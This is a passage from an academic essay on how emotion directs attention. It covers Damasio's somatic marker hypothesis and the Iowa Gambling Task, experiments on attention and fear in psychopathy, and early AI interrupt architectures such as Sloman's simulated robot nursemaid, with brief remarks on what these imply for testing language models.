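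Saver gave Elliot five tests. In one, a character has broken a spouse's flowerpot, and Elliot had to think of ways to keep the spouse from getting angry. In another, a bank teller hands someone too much money, and Elliot had to say how the story might continue. He was readier than the comparison group to mention the consequences of keeping the money. He was also good at explaining how someone might make friends in a new neighbourhood, and at predicting how a scene in a cartoon would turn out. In the last test, he had to say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why. His reasoning fell between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral development, which Damasio calls an excellent result.

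Elliot therefore still knew what people generally think matters. But only the question about the drug required him to choose. In one session, after listing many good options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio concludes that Elliot's reasoning broke down at or near the point of choosing.

Elliot's decision-making may also have gone wrong earlier, in a way these tests could not detect. Whoever wrote the story about the bank had already picked out the extra money. In a real bank, Elliot would have had to notice it among everything else, and then deal with a teller who might react in ways he did not expect. Damasio points out that the tests were mostly verbal, whereas life also involves sights, sounds and other people's responses.

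*Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) gives some reason to take this seriously. It compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up and further to the side, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone with this kind of damage might know that humiliating a colleague is cruel, yet misread her face when it happens.

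### Somatic markers

Damasio explains cases like Elliot's with the somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for "body"). Suppose a man lent money to a charming acquaintance and never got it back. He felt sick when he found out, and his brain linked that bodily state to this kind of deal. Years later, another charming acquaintance proposes a business venture. As the man imagines signing the contract, a little of the sick feeling returns, before he has calculated anything. It draws his attention to what he could lose, and he either turns the offer down at once or checks the accounts more carefully. Good outcomes can leave pleasant markers in the same way, which help people put up with things like surgery and medical school.

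Markers shorten deliberation but do not replace it. Comparing each of ten options with every other takes 45 comparisons. If bad feelings eliminate seven options straight away, only three comparisons remain. Damasio thinks people who relied on calculation alone would lose track, because they can hold only so much in mind at once.

De Sousa had already argued that emotions narrow the options people consider. Damasio adds an account of how the brain might do this, which is part of what Dennett had found missing. Damasio thinks people are born disposed to avoid pain and seek pleasure, and that most markers form as punishment and reward during upbringing attach these reactions to particular situations.

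Like de Sousa's scenarios, markers are therefore only as good as the experience behind them. Damasio accepts this and cites Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s and 1940s as examples of a "sick culture" overcoming normal brains.

According to *Unconscious knowledge*, once the brain has learned a marker, it can often reproduce the marker's effect without involving the body, through what Damasio calls an "as if" loop. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if someone decides well and shows no bodily reaction, a defender can say that the brain used this loop.

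### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group tested the hypothesis with a card game, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe. The player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, though nobody tells the player that. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the pattern of losses, which produces these averages:

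| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in each ten cards | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$25 |

The expected value of a card is the win minus the average loss. For deck B, this is 100 − (1/10 × 1,250) = −$25. For deck D, it is 50 − (1/10 × 250) = +$25. The decks with bigger wins lose money overall, but players take a while to find this out because deck B has no losses for about the first eight cards.

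In an experiment published in 1997, the group also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Healthy players began to react in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. According to the researchers, these reactions and a preference for the good decks both appeared before players could say which decks were bad. On average, players had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th.

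Patients with ventromedial damage reacted after they won or lost, but not beforehand, and they kept choosing from the bad decks. Several did so even after working out which decks were bad, much as Elliot had ignored what he knew about his business partner.

### Whether the body does the choosing

The claim that healthy players chose well before they knew why has not held up. The researchers had asked them only broad questions, such as what they knew about the game, and people often leave out what they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students the same broad questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck and estimated how much it paid, how often it lost and how much. From the 20th card on, most of the second group could identify a deck that had done well for them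 so far. Those who were choosing well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. It holds that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know, and the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them seem to lack that signal. They also pointed out that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. But the 1997 experiment lacked the detailed questionnaire, so neither study could show whether the bodily reaction or the knowledge came first in the same player.

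Even a reaction that comes before a choice might not guide it. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players then reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks, but still preferred them. Skin conductance may therefore reflect how much is at stake rather than whether a deck is bad. Damasio's group answered that the reaction could be a positive marker in the new game and a negative one in the old. If so, players must use something else to distinguish the two kinds of marker, and skin conductance alone can't show what that is.

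The patients may also have done badly because they found it hard to give up a choice that used to pay, since Deck B looks excellent at first. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues suggest that giving up an old choice itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. But Maia and McClelland (2005) point out that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the striatum causes similar trouble with switching choices, so the signal may never need to go through the body.

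The result with reordered cards is the hardest for Damasio's group to explain, because a patient without somatic markers should have had trouble with that game too. It weakens the gambling task as evidence for the hypothesis much more than it weakens the case of Elliot, whose troubles did not depend on card order. He evidently could not turn what he knew into sensible choices, perhaps because he had lost feeling, or perhaps because he had lost some other process that gives options their value.

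The game also provides little evidence about moral salience, because players don't have to notice for themselves that a deck exists or that a loss has occurred, and choosing badly hurts only the player.

### Damage in infancy

Elliot had more than thirty years of ordinary emotional life before his operation. A few people have had similar damage since infancy, and their deficits are more revealing. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* discusses two of them, whom Anderson and colleagues studied in 1999. One was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old, and the other had a tumour removed when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with brothers or sisters who behaved normally.

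When the researchers tested them, at 20 and 23, both had normal intelligence, but they stole, lied constantly, and showed no guilt. They played the gambling game much as people injured in adulthood do, and had no skin reactions before choosing from the bad decks. But they did badly on the kind of verbal test that Elliot passed. They thought of few solutions to social problems, and approached moral dilemmas mainly by considering how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to. The researchers suggest that the two may never have acquired the social and moral knowledge that Elliot kept.

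The researchers had seen more than 25 patients injured in adulthood, who generally did not steal or attack people. According to *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) also argue that the risk to moral judgement depends on both age at injury and the part of the brain affected. Two other groups found that earlier damage did less harm to general thinking but more to social and moral reasoning.

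One natural explanation is that people need feeling to learn what matters but can keep much of that knowledge without it. If being told off never makes a child feel bad, she may not learn what the telling-off was about. The girl who was run over hardly responded to punishment as a toddler. But two cases are too few to establish this explanation, and the injuries differed. The male patient's injury affected only the right side of the brain and extended well beyond the ventromedial region. Both patients also had trouble with a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, which has nothing to do with other people's feelings. Their moral ignorance may have been one result of a wider difficulty in learning from experience.

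### Learning from text instead

If the explanation is right, Elliot's good answers are not evidence that anyone could have learned them without feeling. But some learners without feeling might still succeed where the early patients failed. Those patients grew up among people who explained the rules to them, and explanation was not enough. Training, however, adjusts a language model's parameters whether or not the model has any feelings about its errors. Maia and McClelland mention the possibility that some unconscious learning in people might similarly work like adjusting the connections in a neural network, with no help from the body. A model could learn what the early patients did not, because most of the people who wrote its training text had learned it with their feelings intact.

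A language model is also unlike Elliot. He had once been moved by the things he could still describe, whereas a model learns from other people's descriptions. He had trouble choosing among the options he listed, but a model may not have that trouble, because developers train it to favor some answers over others.

A current model would probably do well on Saver's tests, but so did Elliot, even though his life was in ruins. Good answers to short written problems are therefore weak evidence of how a model would act over a long task, where it has to notice things nobody has pointed out and deal with the results of its earlier choices.

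## Psychopathy: whether feeling or attention is missing

Elliot mainly harmed himself. People with psychopathy can often say what is right as well as he could, but they are much more likely to harm others. The traditional explanation is that they feel too little, so that threats do not frighten them and other people's suffering does not move them. A rival explanation is that they can be frightened or moved but often aren't, because they miss the threat or the suffering when they are busy with something else. On that view the lack of emotion results from poor attention, and we can learn little from psychopathy about what happens to attention when emotion is missing.

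Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, a lack of empathy and guilt, and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, described patients who were typically free from delusions and, as *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* notes, "incapable of anxiety".

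In prisons, researchers usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (somewhat present) or 2 (present), for a total between 0 and 40. The items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers affective and interpersonal deficits, and Factor 2 covers antisocial, impulsive and disorganised behaviour (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019, *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*). Two men can therefore get the same total for different reasons, one mostly because he is cold and manipulative and the other mostly because he has a long history of fighting. Outside prisons, researchers often rely on self-report questionnaires, which may be less reliable because lying is one of the traits being measured.

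### Two explanations

Victor, a used car salesman, is about to sell a recent widow a car for twice what it is worth. Her voice shakes as she mentions that the price is most of her savings, and he hands her the pen to sign.

The psychologist David Lykken would say that Victor feels too little fear. In the 1950s, Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock. Most people soon start to sweat slightly at the sound, but psychopathic participants sweated less, as *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* recounts. Someone who does not dread punishment has less reason to avoid what leads to it, and may learn little from being punished as a child.

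James Blair explains psychopathy in terms of how people respond to others' distress. Most children find it unpleasant to see someone frightened or crying, so they come to dislike doing things that frighten or upset people. A child who didn't find it unpleasant would not learn this dislike. On Blair's account, Victor hears the widow's voice shake but isn't bothered by it.

Joseph Newman proposed the response modulation hypothesis, that people with psychopathy have trouble shifting their attention from a task to anything that is not part of it. On this account, Victor is concentrating on the sale and barely registers the widow's voice. If his task had been to judge how she was feeling, her distress would have affected him much as it would affect anyone else.

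Newman's hypothesis applies to neutral information as well as emotional information. It also implies that psychopathic people are unusually hard to distract, and in several experiments they were. Neither Lykken's theory nor Blair's predicts this.

Victor's behavior at work fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher has to direct people's attention to the threat or the distress and see whether the normal reaction appears.

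### The startle experiments

Newman, Curtin and colleagues (2010), in *Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders*, did this for threat with 125 prisoners. Letters appeared on a screen in different colours, and one colour meant an electric shock might follow. Occasional bursts of loud noise made the prisoners blink. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid, so the researchers measured fear by how much harder the prisoners blinked on threatening trials than on safe ones, a difference called fear-potentiated startle.

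The prisoners saw the same kinds of letters in every condition, but their task varied. In one condition they responded to the letter's colour, which predicted shocks, so their attention was on the threat. In another they said whether the letter was upper or lower case. In a third they said whether it matched the letter two places earlier, which is harder because they had to keep a sequence in mind. The colour still predicted shocks in the last two conditions but was irrelevant to the task.

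The prisoners' startle was unrelated to their psychopathy scores when they were attending to colour, but those with higher scores showed weaker startle when they were attending to something else. The two kinds of letter task gave similar results, so the researchers combined them. The pattern was essentially unchanged when they used only the scores for interpersonal and affective traits, which is important because an emotional deficit ought to explain those traits best.

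The experiment counts against the simplest version of Lykken's theory, which says that psychopathic people cannot produce a normal fear reaction. It is less relevant to Blair's theory because it did not involve anyone else's suffering. Blinking is also a reflex, so the prisoners' blinks do not show how frightened they felt.

Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011), in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, then tested at what point psychopathic offenders miss a threat. They showed 87 new prisoners a colored box and a letter, which was a capital or small "n". A red box meant that a shock might follow, and a green box meant that it would not. Either the box or the letter appeared first, and the other joined it a fifth of a second later.

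| Prisoner's task | First to appear | Startle in prisoners with high psychopathy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the box | Box | Normal |
| Colour of the box | Letter | Normal |
| Case of the letter | Box | Normal overall, but reduced if they also had high working memory capacity |
| Case of the letter | Letter | Reduced |

So psychopathic prisoners generally failed to react to the threat only when it was irrelevant to the task and appeared after the letter. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues describe this as an early bottleneck. Once a psychopathic prisoner's attention has settled on the letter, he does not react to the red box, but if the box appears before that, he reacts to it like anyone else. Those with high working memory capacity were apparently able to keep the letter task in mind well enough to ignore the box even when it came first.

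The researchers later reanalysed the same data and found that psychopathy was not simply the opposite of anxiety, at least in this task. Anxious prisoners startled more strongly when the box came first and they had to report it. Psychopathy mattered in a different condition. How strongly people react to a threat they are attending to can apparently vary separately from how readily a threat interrupts them.

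This helps explain Victor's case, but only partly. He had been talking to the widow for some time before her voice shook, so his attention was already on the sale, as the prisoners' was on the letter. But the red box was visible for a fraction of a second, whereas she may have been upset for several minutes. A bottleneck that operates within a fifth of a second does not obviously explain how anyone could keep missing her distress.

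An older finding fits the attention theory badly. Psychopathic people tend to show weak startle when they look at unpleasant pictures, even though looking at the picture is the whole task in those experiments. They may be attending to the picture without attending to the unpleasant part of it. In a study of 63 offenders, reduced startle showed up for complicated unpleasant pictures, in which more details compete with the upsetting one for attention. This explanation is reasonable, but if every missing reaction counts as evidence that the person's attention was on something else, nothing could count against the theory. Researchers have to specify beforehand, as Newman's group did with the letters, what is inside the person's focus.

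### How well the two accounts hold up

Most of the startle evidence comes from one group of researchers. Their University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, claims to have "convincingly demonstrated" that reduced fear in psychopathy is secondary to attention. The wider literature is less convincing. *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 samples totalling 7,340 participants and found a correlation of .20 between psychopathy and the kind of difficulty Newman's hypothesis predicts, which means the two share only 4 per cent of their variation.

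The correlation appeared with emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones, which is the analysis's best evidence that something other than weak emotion is involved. But Smith and Lilienfeld also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true correlation may be lower. They concluded that the hypothesis conflicts with several replicated findings and is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole. Defenders of the hypothesis replied that Smith and Lilienfeld had confused the theory with the tasks used to test it, and had favoured the low-fear theory. The first complaint may have some merit, since a task that measures response modulation badly will produce a weak correlation even if the theory is true, but it isn't evidence that the correlation is larger than .20.

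The low-fear theory is no better supported. "Fear" can mean detecting a threat, reacting to it with the body, or feeling afraid, and much of the older research did not distinguish these. Reviewers who separated them in 2016 found evidence that psychopathic people are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but far less compelling evidence that they feel less fear. This matters for anyone who treats psychopathy as a natural experiment in living without fear, because most people take fear to mean the feeling, and that is where the evidence for a deficit seems weakest.

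The feeling is also the hardest part to measure. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, criminals with very high psychopathy scores learned that certain faces went with something unpleasant. Those with the most severe affective traits had the weakest skin reactions to these faces but rated them as more negative than other participants did. One explanation the researchers offer is that these men were giving the answers they thought a normal person would give. If so, their reports are of little use, and would be of equally little use if they had claimed to feel nothing.

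Recent research has not produced a simpler picture:

- *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports that psychopaths' amygdalae distinguished more strongly between threatening and safe signals than other people's did. So-called primary psychopaths, usually regarded as the less anxious kind, also showed clear skin reactions. Weak reactions appeared only in the secondary kind.
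- Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017), in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment*, found that fearful faces failed to speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits. But when *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without, a fearful expression affected how fast they responded to a face about equally in both groups. The results were roughly five times more likely if psychopathy made no difference to this effect than if it did.
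- Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, pooled 28 results and found an average correlation of .01 between total psychopathy scores and emotional responsiveness, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.13 to .14.

An average near zero could mean that psychopathy is unrelated to emotional reactions in the laboratory, or that reactions were weak in some tasks and normal or strong in others. Newman's hypothesis predicts something like the second pattern, but so would a theory on which "psychopathy" covers several different conditions. The results for primary and secondary psychopaths give that theory some support.

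Another possibility is that psychopathic people detect threats and enjoy what they feel. In the 2025 study that recounts Lykken's work, people with more psychopathic traits approached and evaluated frightening material in ways that suggest they enjoy it. If Victor finds the prospect of getting caught exciting, the danger may be highly salient to him without deterring him.

### Empathy on request

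Fear of an electric shock is very different from concern for a widow. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the closest parallel to the startle experiments for empathy, a brain-imaging study by Meffert and colleagues (2013). People with and without psychopathy watched films in which someone hurt another person's hand. In one condition they simply watched, and in another they tried to imagine what the person was feeling. The researchers also did to the participants' own hands what the films had shown, to compare each participant's brain activity while watching pain and while feeling it.

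People without psychopathy showed overlap between these two patterns even when they were only watching. Participants with psychopathy showed much less overlap when they only watched, but about as much as the others when they tried to imagine the person's feelings. Meffert and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy can share another person's pain but do not do so spontaneously.

The review calls this interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the only evidence is brain activity. A psychopathic man who tries to imagine the pain in someone else's hand might do it by thinking hard about his own, which would be hard to distinguish from sympathy on a brain scan. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports a conflicting result from the same year, summarized in its subtitle as "imagining another in pain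 does not evoke empathy". Instructions to imagine someone's pain therefore do not always help.

Other research mostly suggests that instructions make a difference. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* reports that psychopathic people produced a wide range of emotional responses when researchers asked them to try, and distinguishes what they "cannot" do from what they "do not" do. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that people with psychopathic traits take someone's perspective about as well as others do when a task explicitly requires it, but considerably worse when it does not.

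Children show a similar pattern. Some children with serious behaviour problems also have callous-unemotional traits, which *The anatomy of empathy* describes as the childhood form of psychopathic traits. In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues reported that boys with these traits had trouble recognising fear in faces, and that telling them to look at the eyes largely removed the problem, as it did for S.M. As far as anyone knew, the boys' amygdalae were intact, so their difficulty need not have the same cause as S.M.'s.

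*Mapping the Specific Pathways to Early-Onset Mental Health Disorders*, a plan for a study of young children, cites work suggesting that children who don't attend to their parents' emotions may later have problems with empathy and conscience. A child who rarely looks at his mother when he is unsure would have fewer chances to learn what is dangerous, funny or painful, even if he were able to learn from her reactions. But he may rarely look because faces have never meant much to him. Observing that such children look less at eyes does not show whether the inattention or the indifference to faces came first.

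### What psychopathic people know about right and wrong

Blair also tested his theory on moral judgement. Young children usually understand that a teacher's permission would make it fine to talk in class, which breaks a convention, but not to hit another child, which breaks a moral rule. In 1995, Blair reported that psychopathic offenders did not draw this distinction. He argued that if other people's distress had never upset them, they would have no way to tell rules that prevent suffering from other rules.

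However, the offenders mistakenly treated the conventional offences as though they too were wrong whatever anyone said. This is surprising, because someone who could not see what is bad about hitting might be expected to treat hitting as a mere convention. One explanation is that the offenders condemned everything in order to seem reformed.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a version of the task that left less room for this. The prisoners had to classify each offence as a moral wrong or a broken rule, so they could not succeed by condemning them all. Their total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how well they did. This result removes the main evidence that psychopathic people can't tell the two kinds of offence apart, though it doesn't prove that Blair's participants were trying to make a good impression.

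Research with other tests points the same way. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of .14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. The correlation was .16 for dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and .10, which was not statistically significant, for tests in which people say which reasons matter most. It was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, so even .14 may be too high. Results also varied widely between studies.

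This 2 per cent of shared variation may not all reflect a moral failing. In the dilemmas, the researchers counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the psychopathic answer. Someone who would push a man off a bridge to stop a train from killing five others might be callous, or might have concluded after careful thought that five deaths are worse than one. A second analysis, of questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant, may be more informative. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26) and to fairness (−.17). But the correlation for harm was not significantly larger than those for the other considerations, so it is weak evidence of a specific indifference to suffering.

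Marshall and colleagues discuss the view of Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser that psychopathic people know what is right but do not care. Victor may well be like that. If Newman is right, though, Victor may instead fail to notice what matters, even though he knows what is right and would care to some extent if he noticed. The tests could not distinguish these possibilities because, like Elliot's, they directed attention to what mattered, as the instruction to report the colour did in the startle experiment. *Rational, emotional, or both?* mentions evidence that psychopathic people's moral evaluations, like their empathy, differ more from other people's when they have to arise spontaneously. A better way to test moral salience would be to give prisoners some other task and see whether they notice a wrong that has nothing to do with it.

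This possibility also affects how much we should blame Victor. If he is like John on the subway, a colleague who whispers "She can't afford this" might make him stop. If he simply does not care, the whisper would not stop him and might even lead him to close the sale faster. Someone who has cheated customers for years has probably heard a few such whispers, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole problem.

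### Which comes first

The startle experiments show that attention can control whether an emotional reaction occurs, but they leave open whether emotion also influences attention. The less psychopathic prisoners were also trying to report letters, and the red box affected them anyway, so something about it must have registered and interrupted them. If this was a rapid evaluation of the box as dangerous, of the kind Scherer's theory describes, the psychopathic prisoners may have had a weaker version of it. Their evaluation would have been too weak to draw their attention away from the letter, and making them report the colour would have compensated for that.

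So a defender of the emotional account can accept every result in the two experiments. The results with neutral tasks are harder to explain, since evaluating danger weakly would not make someone overlook a detail that is neither dangerous nor upsetting. The correlation is small and may be inflated, but it suggests that at least part of the difficulty lies in shifting attention generally. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues have published preliminary evidence that training on tasks designed around these difficulties can improve the reactions of psychopathic offenders. If larger trials confirm this, it would favour the attentional account, particularly if practice with entirely unemotional material restored reactions to threat.

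In everyday life, a lack of feeling and a lack of attention probably make each other worse. Someone who isn't interrupted by distress learns less about it, which gives him less reason to let it interrupt him later. After thirty years of this, Victor may lack both, each partly because of the other.

Psychopathy is therefore much weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim that emotions direct attention to what matters. Psychopathic people seem to feel a good deal in the right conditions, and nobody has shown that they overlook moral features *because* of what they do not feel. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that someone can recognise what matters when asked about it and still fail to react to it while doing something else.

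That point also bears on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's 2010 suggestion that robots which merely followed moral rules, without emotions, would be "psychopathic" and therefore dangerous. The word fits Cleckley's description better than it fits the later evidence. Psychopathic people often break rules and pursue their own interests, and many can produce emotional reactions when asked, so they are unlike a robot that follows rules without feeling. A robot without emotions need not be selfish. Nor need it have trouble shifting its attention, since a lack of feelings doesn't determine how narrowly a machine concentrates on its task.

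A machine could resemble Victor in a more specific way if it reliably identified the widow's distress when asked about it but ignored it when its task was to complete the sale. Researchers could test for this by keeping the conversation the same and changing only the machine's task, without first deciding whether the machine feels anything.

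## A simulated nursemaid: emotions as interrupts in early artificial intelligence

A machine busy closing a sale will respond to a customer's distress only if something can interrupt the task. Few programs of the 1960s allowed for this. The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1963 that programs, unlike people, had no feelings and did not serve several motives at once. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought he could fix both problems together. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, starts by assuming that the brain can do only a few things at a time.

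A system like this can serve many needs by putting them in a queue. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat. This works if her needs take up only a small part of her time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. But if she is crossing a road when a car comes round the corner, the car will hit her before "avoid the car" reaches the front of the queue.

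Simon concluded that such a system also needs an interrupt mechanism, a process that monitors for other demands while the main task continues and can set that task aside. He thought three kinds of thing trigger interruptions in people: sudden events, bodily needs such as thirst, and worrying thoughts that come up from memory. He identified emotion with this mechanism. He thought the racing heart and the feeling mostly follow from the interruption, and he said little about them. He also admitted that his theory probably doesn't explain why music moves people.

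Experience changes what interrupts a person. A new cyclist keeps stopping mid-conversation to look at the road, while a practised one can talk and ride at once. Simon adds that an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict how they will react. This is good for the salesman, but interruptions that serve one person's goals don't necessarily serve anyone else's. If he has heard hundreds of shaking voices, another one may no longer interrupt him.

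In 1987, the psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed a more elaborate theory, in which the mind is a set of modules that can send one another signals without any detailed message. When the prospects of a plan change sharply, such a signal puts the whole system into one of about five modes: happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger or disgust. Each mode favours certain goals and actions and tends to inhibit the other modes. If a traveller's train stops in a tunnel on the way to the airport, for example, anxiety might make her forget her novel and start working out other routes.

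Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, object that people constantly change plans without feeling any emotion. Someone who finds that a shop has run out of milk usually goes to the next one. Requiring the goal to be important doesn't solve the problem, because people can revise plans for very important goals quite unemotionally.

Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher had already suggested another approach in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They argued that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when the frustration of one motive disturbs the pursuit of others. On this view, a robot with enough motives could have emotions even if nobody designed it to have them.

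### The nursery

Sloman first described a robot nursemaid in 1986, and he and Luc Beaudoin worked out a detailed design for it at the University of Birmingham. In the design, the babies are robots that wander around a simulated nursery bordered by ditches. A baby can fall into a ditch, run out of battery or become ill, and babies in crowded areas start to hit one another. Simple robot nannies patrol the nursery and report to the nursemaid, an immobile machine outside, which orders them to do things like pick up a baby or take it to the recharging point.

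The nursemaid deals with a problem roughly as follows:

1. A process generates a motive. When a nanny finds a baby too close to a ditch, it sends a signal giving the baby's identity, position and distance from the edge. The nursemaid also generates some motives itself, for example when a baby is missing from its picture of the nursery.
2. A simple rule gives the motive a number, its insistence, which is a quick guess at how important and urgent it is. A baby's insistence rises as it gets closer to a ditch or as its battery runs down.
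3. A filter compares the insistence with a threshold and blocks motives that fall below it. The threshold rises when the nursemaid is planning something urgent and important.
4. The nursemaid manages the motives that get through. It assesses their importance, urgency and cost, decides which to think about first, and makes a plan. If it runs out of time, it can send the nannies an incomplete plan. A sufficiently insistent new motive can interrupt any of this.

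The filter has to come before the assessment because assessing a motive takes time. Without a filter, the nursemaid might end up like Dennett's robot R2D1, too busy dismissing things to act.

In Beaudoin and Sloman's example, the nursemaid first deals with an overcrowded area, which has an insistence of 3. It then starts on a baby's low battery, which has an insistence of 4, but infers that an older baby has gone missing. This has an insistence of 5, so the nursemaid breaks off, asks every nanny what it can see, and then returns to the battery. Meanwhile, it pays no attention to a second baby's low battery.

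The 1991 paper describes a design that Beaudoin was still implementing. Wright and Sloman's *MINDER1* (1997) reports a working program that carries out part of it. In *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (Oxford University Press, 2016), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden says the program models some aspects of anxiety and calls it the best example of work that takes the complexity of emotions seriously.

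### A battery and a ditch

An example with invented numbers shows how the filter can go wrong. One baby has 3 per cent of its charge left and loses one percentage point a minute. Another is two metres from a ditch. Suppose the insistence of a low battery is 12 divided by the percentage of charge left, and the insistence of a nearby ditch is 12 divided by the distance in metres. A motive passes the filter if its insistence is at least the threshold, which is 3 when the nursemaid has little to do and 5 when it is planning how to separate fighting babies.

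| Motive | Insistence | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge the first baby | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | Gets through | Blocked |
| Move the second baby from the ditch | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 | Gets through | Gets through |

With the low threshold, the nursemaid considers both motives. The second baby could fall within seconds, so a nanny goes to the ditch first. The first baby has three minutes left and the trip to the recharging point takes two and a half, so another nanny must set off with it within half a minute. The nursemaid gives both orders in time.

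With the high threshold, the nursemaid considers only the ditch. The battery motive becomes more insistent as the charge falls, and its insistence reaches 5 after 36 seconds, when the charge is 2.4 per cent. The nursemaid then responds at once, but the baby has 2.4 minutes of charge left for a 2.5-minute journey, and it dies six seconds from the recharging point.

The nursemaid worked as designed. It would have sent a nanny in time if it had considered the battery, just as John would have stood up if he had noticed the woman with the bags. The rule measures only distance, so the second baby may have been standing still with its back to the ditch. In that case, the filter would have blocked a very important motive while letting through one that hardly mattered.

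A better rule for batteries would allow for the length of the journey. But the nanny would then have to work out a route and check whether other nannies were free, and the filter is supposed to postpone that kind of calculation. A lower threshold would have saved this baby, but also let more interruptions delay the plan for stopping the fight. Beaudoin and Sloman accept that a filter has to be quick and will therefore make mistakes.

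### Emotions nobody put in

The design can get into states that resemble fear or grief, although it has no component for either. Suppose the nursemaid decides it cannot help a baby near a ditch because every nanny is busy. The baby is still near the ditch, so the signals keep coming. They are insistent enough to get through the filter and keep interrupting the nursemaid's plans for babies it could save.

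In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) call such a partial or total loss of control over attention "perturbance". They are especially interested in grief, in which thoughts of the dead person keep returning even though nothing can be done. Lloyd gives a gentler example in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*. He was working on his reply to their paper while his one-year-old daughter opened and closed a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and could no longer think about the paper.

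Wright and Sloman report that perturbance can emerge in MINDER1 from the interactions of its parts. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that human grief works in the same way, and *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* does not claim that the human mind has this architecture. Some commentators thought that information processing was too narrow a notion to explain human emotions. In *Response to the Commentaries*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin expected many readers to share this worry, and acknowledged that one notion of information processing could not explain what they wanted theirs to explain. The nursemaid, however, does more than store and retrieve facts, because a fact about a ditch gives it a motive to act.

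Sloman's general view is that emotional states are by-products, like the traffic jams that form without being designed in any city with enough cars and junctions. In a post on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, Sloman wrote that an intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing motives needs mechanisms that can "incidentally" produce emotional states.

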